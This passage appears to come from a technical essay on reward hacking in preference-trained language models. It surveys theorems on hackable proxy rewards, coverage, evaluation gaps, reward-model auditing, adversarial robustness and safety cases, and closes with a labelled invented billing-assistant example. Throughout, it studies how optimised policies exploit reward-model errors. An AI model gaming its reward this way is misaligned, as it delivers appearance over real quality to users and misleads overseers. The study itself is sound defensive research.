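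The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. It also applies under a KL or chi-squared limit, because such a limit still allows small changes to the reference policy in every direction.

Harmless simplifications can exist when the set of policies is finite. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

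According to the original theorem, a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy exists for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) don't all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and a proxy can only rank two policies correctly, reverse them or tie them.

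*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable on two policies, the optimised policy and the reference. This means that if the optimised policy has the higher repaired reward, its true reward is no lower than the reference policy's. The guarantee is useful for a finished run, but it doesn't cover earlier checkpoints or further training.

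Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts tiny losses and policies that training would never find, and a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. For learned simulators, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes the corresponding definition by ignoring disagreements of at most ε. The same argument works for reward models. If the average error is at most ε under every policy in a set, the proxy cannot prefer one policy by more than ε while the true reward prefers another by more than ε, because the errors under the two policies would then add up to more than 2ε.

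For policies with a coverage coefficient of at most C, ε can be set to √(C · MSE). With C = 4 and an MSE of 0.0001, the two rewards cannot rank a pair of policies in opposite orders with both gaps above 0.02. A proof can therefore exclude serious harm, but only by limiting both the set of policies and the error. The lower bound for best-of-N selection and its alternatives also shows that every selection method needs coverage.

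### Qualities that the evaluation leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that reward hacking is inevitable for another reason. They adapt a result from economics that workers neglect tasks their employer can't measure. Their argument starts from four axioms: quality has several dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, the AI system responds to the evaluation, and the system has limited effort to divide among the dimensions.

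The proof also assumes that the system behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of qualities. An evaluated quality has the weight λ · (reward weight) + (1 − λ) · (true weight), where λ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the evaluation. Any other quality has only the weight (1 − λ) · (true weight), so qualities outside the evaluation get less effort than they should.

For example, suppose fluency and accuracy both have a true weight of 1, but the evaluation covers only fluency, also with a weight of 1. If λ = 0.5 and each quality grows with the square root of effort, an even split of effort would be best, but the system puts 80% of its effort into fluency, which lowers total quality by 5%.

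The proof assumes that the evaluation ignores some dimension of quality altogether, which is stronger than the second axiom. A single score equal to the true weighted sum satisfies the axiom, because it has fewer dimensions than quality does, yet it causes no distortion. Some evaluations do ignore a dimension, such as the judge in the clinical-notes experiment, which didn't check whether vital signs were real, but an evaluation doesn't have to ignore one just because it is finite.

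The third axiom is also weaker than exact maximisation. Wang and Huang propose a test of whether a system's behaviour fits any objective of this form, but they leave experiments to future work. The fourth axiom matters less when the same effort improves several qualities. For example, careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, and Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the effect.

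A fifth axiom concerns agents with tools, where interactions between pairs of tools add further qualities. If every pair adds one, 20 tools bring at least 210 qualities. As tools are added, the share of qualities evaluated shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang conclude that the harm grows without limit, but their conclusion assumes, without proof, that harm always rises as the evaluated share falls. In the example above with 100 equally important qualities, overall quality falls by 5% if the evaluation covers 50 of them and by only 0.5% if it covers one.

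### When the true reward is outside the model's reach

A reward model that can't represent some quality violates realisability. Suppose a reward model can only score responses in proportion to their length. Responses A, B and C have lengths 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0. The reference policy produces A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time.

With unlimited comparisons of these responses, the fitted score rises by about 0.89 per unit of length, because most of the informative pairs compare A with B. C therefore gets the highest score. With β = 0.1, the exponentially tilted policy produces C 99% of the time, and the average true reward falls from about 0.5 to below 0.01.

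DPO with an unrestricted policy would learn the right preferences from the same data and give B almost every time. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* generalises this comparison, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. If only the reward family is too small, DPO finds the best policy but standard RLHF may not. If only the policy family is too small, RLHF finds the best available policy but DPO may not. If both are too small, either method can do better, unless the two families match exactly, in which case they perform equally well.

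The paper argues that a restricted policy family is the more realistic problem, because even a simple reward can have a complicated best policy. Small tests with a 774-million-parameter model used frozen layers to restrict each family. The results matched the direction predicted by the theory when only one family was restricted.

The paper also proposes measuring a reward model's quality by the mean squared error in score differences between pairs of outputs from the policy trained with it. In the length example, this error is misleadingly low, at 0.05 for the trained policy compared with 0.07 for the reference policy, because the trained policy gives the same bad response nearly every time and the error is zero for a pair of identical responses. When each pair has one output from each policy, the error is 3.3.

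A developer can show that realisability fails but cannot confirm that it holds. In the example, people prefer B to C 73% of the time, but the reward model predicts 29%. A developer who examined comparisons of B with C separately would find the mismatch, but these make up only about 1% of all comparisons, too few to affect average accuracy much.

### Estimating coverage for long text

A language model assigns an exact probability to any text, so a developer can estimate C for a trained policy by sampling outputs from it, calculating π/π₀ for each one and taking the average. This estimate is correct on average over repeated samples, but for long text a single estimate is usually far too low.

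Over a long response, log(π/π₀) is the sum of many token-level terms, so suppose it is normally distributed. If the KL divergence is 10, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation must be about 4.5 for the probabilities to sum to 1. C is then e^20, or about 485 million. Half of that value comes from outputs with a log-ratio above 30, which the policy produces about once in 250,000 draws. An estimate from 1,000 outputs would typically be around a seventh of the true value.

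The same 1,000 outputs would give the KL divergence to within about 0.3. Since C is at least e raised to the KL divergence, sampling gives a reliable lower limit of roughly 22,000, but no upper limit. Sampling can also miss small changes in the policy. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, C is 101, but a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of missing that response. The estimate would then be 0.99, even though C is always at least 1.

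Most regret bounds need C for the comparison policy, but nobody can sample from an ideal policy to estimate it. If a program can check the answers, one divided by the share of the reference policy's answers that are correct is a usable value. For open-ended text, the comparison policy could be the reference policy restricted to the tenth of its responses that people like best, which has C = 10. The bound then guarantees only performance close to that of this fairly modest policy.

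The denominator can also be unknown. PRISM contains responses from 21 models, and without all their probabilities nobody can calculate how likely a response was to enter the data. A developer who needs an upper limit on C therefore has to use a method that imposes one, as best-of-N selection does.

### Testing the optimisation assumption

A developer can partly check whether training has reached the exact optimum, which is the exponential tilt. At that optimum, r − β · log(π/π₀) has the same value for every response to a given prompt, so any spread among sampled responses shows that the policy isn't the optimum. The check misses responses that the policy no longer gives, so after a coverage collapse the value can be nearly constant across the samples even though the policy isn't the optimum.

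A run's progress in a fixed time depends on the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order (variance)^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. For policies with a separate adjustable number for each response, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

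In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. They made one by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.111. The others correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the initial policy's outputs and had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly.

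After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the initial policy's outputs, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations cover only six reward models, and the researchers deliberately gave one of them perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation isn't evidence that accuracy reduces the gain. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and could fall.

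Any guarantee that assumes the exact optimum ranks reward models by their errors alone, but a short optimisation run can reverse that ranking. Unlike coverage, reward variance is easy to measure, by sampling the policy's responses and scoring them.

### Measuring the reward model's errors

Measuring the MSE in the bounds requires numerical grades for the reference policy's outputs. Suppose each mistake by the reward model has a squared error of 1 and C is 100. Reducing √(C · MSE) to 0.1 then requires at most one mistake per 10,000 outputs. To establish this with 95% confidence, people would have to grade about 30,000 outputs without finding any mistakes.

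*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs no new grades. It takes existing comparisons and alters either the prompt or the responses. Changes to the prompt include typos or a random web link, and changes to the responses include synonyms, Markdown formatting or translation. For each pair, the test measures how much the alteration lowers the reward model's confidence in the preferred response, where confidence is σ(score gap).

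A significance test checks whether an average drop could be due to chance by randomly flipping the signs of the individual drops many times and counting how often the new average is at least as extreme as the real one. The reported effect size is the average drop divided by its standard deviation, and the results are corrected to account for testing ten alterations at once.

On chat comparisons, 22 of the 26 reward models showed at least one significant drop. Translation caused one in all 22, with effect sizes up to 0.74. However, Zang and colleagues say that synonyms and translation alter the semantic core of a response. If so, some loss of confidence may be justified.

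A drop also doesn't prove that the scores are biased. Suppose a pair has a score gap of 3, and an alteration is equally likely to raise or lower it by 1. The average gap stays at 3, but average confidence falls from 95.3% to 93.1%, because lowering the gap reduces confidence more than raising it increases confidence. Conversely, a reward model that is confidently wrong both before and after an alteration shows no drop.

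Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, five with low measured risk and five with high. For each reward model, they trained one policy on ordinary data and another on altered data, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The policy trained on altered data tended to do worse in this comparison when the reward model's measured risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is good evidence that the test predicts sensitivity to such alterations. The experiment doesn't measure overoptimisation, because a reward model that produced equally bad policies on both kinds of data would look robust.

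### Three relations between proof and observation

Most of the agreement in the table is about trends, where a theorem predicts that performance will improve or decline as some quantity changes and the experiment shows the same pattern. This is fairly weak evidence for the theorem, because an upper bound on regret doesn't determine the actual regret, and other explanations often predict the same trend. For example, Gao and colleagues' fitted curves already described a rise and fall under best-of-N selection without any theorem about regret.

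Predicting a number is a much harder test. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N selection is accurate when ties are rare, but it doesn't concern reward. Regret bounds contain quantities that nobody has measured, and the sample-size calculation for the max-min objective shows how loose the bounds can be with plausible values for those quantities. A measured regret below a loose bound is consistent with the theorem but hardly tests it, and no measured regret could exceed a vacuous bound. A stricter test would use a small simulated problem in which researchers know the true reward and every assumption holds, so they can calculate both the bound and the actual regret.

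Sometimes a method works where its theorem doesn't apply. Examples include PET with unpenalised PPO, caution with the reward model's own features, and envelope sampling for clinical notes. These results are evidence that the methods work in the settings tested, but the theorems give no reason to expect the same results elsewhere.

Researchers can test whether a theorem identifies the real cause by changing the condition it depends on and keeping everything else fixed. Few of the experiments did this. Zhang and colleagues came closest by deliberately making the tails of the proxy reward heavier.

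## Deciding which robustness claim to put first in a report

A researcher with both a theorem and an experiment must choose which to put first in the abstract. The theorem usually rests on strong assumptions, and the experiment usually covers only a few models. The choice matters even if every sentence in the paper is true, because many readers remember only the opening claim and some will act on it.

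### The case for leading with the proof

An experiment tests only the optimisation that someone ran. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score, 1, to a worthless response that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 draws, and scores everything else correctly. Best-of-100 selection returns that response only 1% of the time, which a small test could easily miss, but best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. With an MSE of 0.0001, the best-of-N error bound, √(N · MSE), reaches 1 at N = 10,000, so a developer can see the danger without running best-of-10,000.

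If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They prefer provable methods to purely heuristic ones.

A proof also states the assumptions it depends on. If a policy does worse than a correct theorem allows, at least one of those assumptions is almost certainly false, and researchers know which assumptions to check. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) draws a similar contrast for classifiers. One counterexample refutes a certified claim, but a single failure doesn't refute a measured accuracy of 60%, because that figure already allows for failures.

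Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers shouldn't penalise a theory paper for having no experiments, and they should weigh its assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature. That standard is reasonable for a conference but weak for a developer, because an assumption can be normal in the literature and still be false for a particular system.

### The case for leading with the measurement

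A measurement is taken on the system that people will use, and it doesn't assume coverage or exact optimisation. The theorem often applies to a different system, because the practical method doesn't meet some of the theorem's conditions.

In the example above, the bound helps only someone who already knows the MSE. A developer who grades 1,000 of the reference policy's responses has a 90% chance of missing the bad one. They would then estimate an MSE of 0 and calculate a bound of 0 at every N.

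Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue against the language of guarantees in a position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A certificate for an image classifier proves that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the predicted class, but not that the prediction is right. In their example, a classifier that gives every image the same label with 75% confidence gets a certificate for every image, despite its low accuracy. Regret bounds have a similar weakness, since a small regret relative to a poor comparison policy is worth little.

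Cullen and colleagues worry that a company that trusts the word "guarantee" will neglect its other safeguards. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence is the more likely result. This is a prediction about how readers behave, and they call for research on how the way certificates are framed affects what users expect.

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another position paper, offers little hope for principled defences of language models, because harmful output has no formal definition and nobody can set a meaningful limit on what an attacker might type. This favours measurement by default, but according to the paper, measurement has become harder too. Language models used as judges judge less well than humans, and a defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly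 while missing whatever the judge misses.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers have long made both kinds of claim about image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, researchers commonly allow each pixel value to change by at most 8/255.

Many measured robustness claims have failed under later attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from a single conference. Seven worked by making the classifier's gradients useless to an attacker, which hid the adversarial examples without removing them. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, and accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of them. The other two defences used adversarial training.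 The study left out two defences with proofs, so it doesn't show that proven claims hold up better than measured ones.

Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, but this was often not enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used existing tools to break all 13 defences it examined, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which partly broke a newer defence, warns that adaptive attacks can also contain bugs.

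Certified claims held, but they covered less. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. One was trained on adversarial examples, and the other was trained so that a verifier could prove its robustness.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Proved robust |
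|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The true share of images on which a network is robust lies between the last two columns. For the certified network, this range is less than one percentage point wide, but the network lost about 20 points of ordinary accuracy. For the adversarially trained network, the range runs from about 0% to 42%. Its lower end is near zero because of the verifier's limits: it couldn't settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also finds that certification still comes with a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

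Proofs also cover fewer inputs as the permitted change grows. With a larger limit and a different measure of distance, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of only 12.5% on CIFAR-10, up from 8.5%.

The limit on permitted changes can itself be wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, then the best result. People also misclassified many of the altered images that still fooled its network, which suggests that the permitted changes had sometimes altered what the image showed. A certificate for such an image would guarantee that the network keeps the original label even though the correct label has changed.

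Much of the advice on evaluating defences in Carlini and colleagues' paper also applies to reward models. They tell researchers to state which attacks a defence should resist, to design attacks against that defence, and to avoid relying on the attack used in training. They also recommend checking that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't raise the success rate, and increasing the permitted change until the attack always succeeds. For a reward model, this would mean searching for responses that get round the new penalty, and raising N or the KL divergence until the true reward falls, because if it never falls, the experiment may only have stopped too early.

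### Where the comparison breaks down

An image verifier is given the network, the image and the exact set of permitted changes, so its certificate is a checked fact about that network. A regret bound usually remains conditional on assumptions about people and data, because it depends on a true reward that nobody can observe.

A limit on the optimisation pressure applied to a reward model is also more believable than a limit on an attacker, because the developer chooses N, the penalty weight and the length of training. Best-of-N selection enforces such a limit. Ordinary training also isn't designed to find the reward model's mistakes, so the history of broken image defences probably exaggerates the risk for a developer who keeps the tested settings. That history is a better guide for a developer who changes the optimiser or trains for longer, because new attacks broke those defences.

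Regret is an average, so one bad response doesn't refute a regret bound the way one altered image refutes a certificate. Refuting the bound takes many grades and a comparison policy to sample from.

Independent checks may also be rarer for reward models than for image classifiers, so a mistaken measurement could go uncorrected for longer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later adaptive attacks bypassed over 50 published defences. It predicts fewer such re-tests for language models because running them takes many more resources.

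### What conferences and safety cases ask for

NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers that leave it out. The claims in the abstract and introduction should match the results and include the important assumptions. Authors should discuss how their assumptions might fail in practice, and state the full assumptions and a complete proof for every theorem. For experiments, they should explain how they chose hyperparameters and what their error bars measure. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for research on language processing, has nearly identical wording on strong assumptions and the scope of claims.

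NeurIPS also asks authors whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. But authors can answer this without saying what failed.

Reviewers can be stricter than the checklist. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which draws on conference reviews, reports that reviewers want authors to show which real settings satisfy a new assumption, and that they hesitate over a result with relaxed assumptions if no matching lower bound shows that the analysis is tight.

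A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines its use for advanced AI. The method includes an assessment of confidence and a process that continues throughout the system's life.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers whether a safety case's argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and whether it is sound, meaning that the premises are also true. A theorem about reward models can establish validity, but only measurement can show that its premises hold for a given system. An untested coverage assumption would be what safety engineers call a defeater, a doubt about the argument. A longer training run can also reopen a doubt that earlier tests had settled.

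### Five questions for choosing the lead

None of these rules determines which claim should come first. The procedure below is not an established standard, but combines these rules with the record from image classification.

1. Is the bound informative at the reported settings? Calculate it, with its constants, for the N, KL divergence or dataset size in the experiment. A vacuous bound should not lead. Neither should one that allows the new policy to be worse than the one the reader already has.
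2. Did the researchers measure each assumption, argue for it or only assume it? A condition that the procedure enforces, such as the N in best-of-N, counts as measured. Any condition that they only argued for or assumed belongs in the same sentence as the claim.
3. Does the tested algorithm match the analysed one? If not, the theorem doesn't cover the result and the result doesn't confirm the theorem.
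4. Did the experiment apply the optimisation pressure expected in use? If not, the claim should give the tested range and stop there.
5. What will the reader do with the claim? Someone deciding whether to release a system mainly needs a measurement of that system. Someone choosing an optimiser that nobody has tested may get more from a theorem's condition for failure.

A report should lead with a guarantee only if the bound is informative, every important assumption has been justified and the theorem covers the algorithm in use. If the bound is uninformative and the experiment applied too little optimisation pressure, neither supports a general claim of robustness, so the abstract should open with the narrow result.

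A theorem proving that a method can fail can go first in a report even if its assumptions are unrealistic, because one valid counterexample is enough to prove it. This holds as long as the abstract says the method "can fail" and not that it "fails".

### An invented result

A company trains a model to answer customers' billing questions. Graders score replies from 0 to 1, and the original model averages 0.62. The researchers run PPO with a chi-squared penalty on two models, three times each. The average score reaches 0.69 at a KL divergence of 12, compared with 0.55 under an ordinary KL penalty. The company plans to train to a KL divergence of about 20.

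The researchers also have a theorem that regret is at most 2 · √(C · MSE) if training finds the exact optimum and the penalty weight is √(MSE/C). Their comparison policy gives only the best tenth of the original model's replies, so C = 10, and those replies average 0.85. They estimate an MSE of 0.01 from 400 graded replies.

The bound of 0.63 isn't vacuous on a scale from 0 to 1, but it guarantees a quality of only 0.85 − 0.63 = 0.22, far below the company's current 0.62. The MSE would have to fall to about 0.0013 before the theorem ruled out a decline.

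The tested algorithm doesn't match the theorem either. With the theorem's penalty weight, about 0.03, the exact optimum makes no reply more than 33 times as likely as it was before optimisation, so its KL divergence can't exceed 3.5. The PPO runs reached 12, so they did not find the optimum. The experiment also stopped well short of the planned optimisation pressure. The report should put the measured result first and claim it only for the range tested.

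A misleading abstract might read: "Our method provably prevents reward hacking, as experiments on two language models confirm." The proof covers a policy that the researchers never trained, so the experiments can't confirm it. The abstract also doesn't state the range over which the method prevents reward hacking.

A sound version would read, "Across three runs on each of two models, our penalty raised average quality from 0.62 to 0.69 at a KL divergence of 12. A standard KL penalty gave 0.55 at the same divergence. A regret bound for the exact optimum motivates our penalty but doesn't apply to these runs."

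Beside that claim, the researchers should report:

- The pressure range, with human grades at several points up to a KL divergence of 12. If quality never fell, they should say that they did not find the point of failure.
- The coverage estimate for the trained policy. A KL divergence of 12 implies a C of more than 160,000, and sampling gives no upper limit.
- The tuning, including which penalty weights they tried, whether they used the human grades to choose one, and the quality at every other weight. The ordinary KL penalty should have had as many attempts.
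- The failures, including runs that collapsed and kinds of question on which replies got worse, even if the averages leave them out.

The case for putting the proof first would be stronger if the company used best-of-4 selection with a more accurate reward model. Suppose the MSE is 0.001 and the selected replies have an average score of 0.72. The average error is then at most √(4 · 0.001), or about 0.06, so true quality is at least about 0.66. Best-of-4 selection guarantees the coverage limit of 4, and the bound holds without assuming an exact optimum.

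The MSE estimate could still be too low, because a sample of 400 grades could easily include no gross errors even if they occur once in 1,000 replies. About 2,000 grades without a gross error would give 95% confidence that such errors don't push the MSE above 0.0025, which is low enough to rule out a decline below 0.62.

Grading a few hundred of the selected replies would give a more precise estimate of their quality than the bound, with less work. But the bound on the average error holds for any rule that picks one of four draws, so a company that changes its selection rule can recalculate the guarantee from the new average score without collecting more grades. If the company expects to make such a change, the report should put the proof first.
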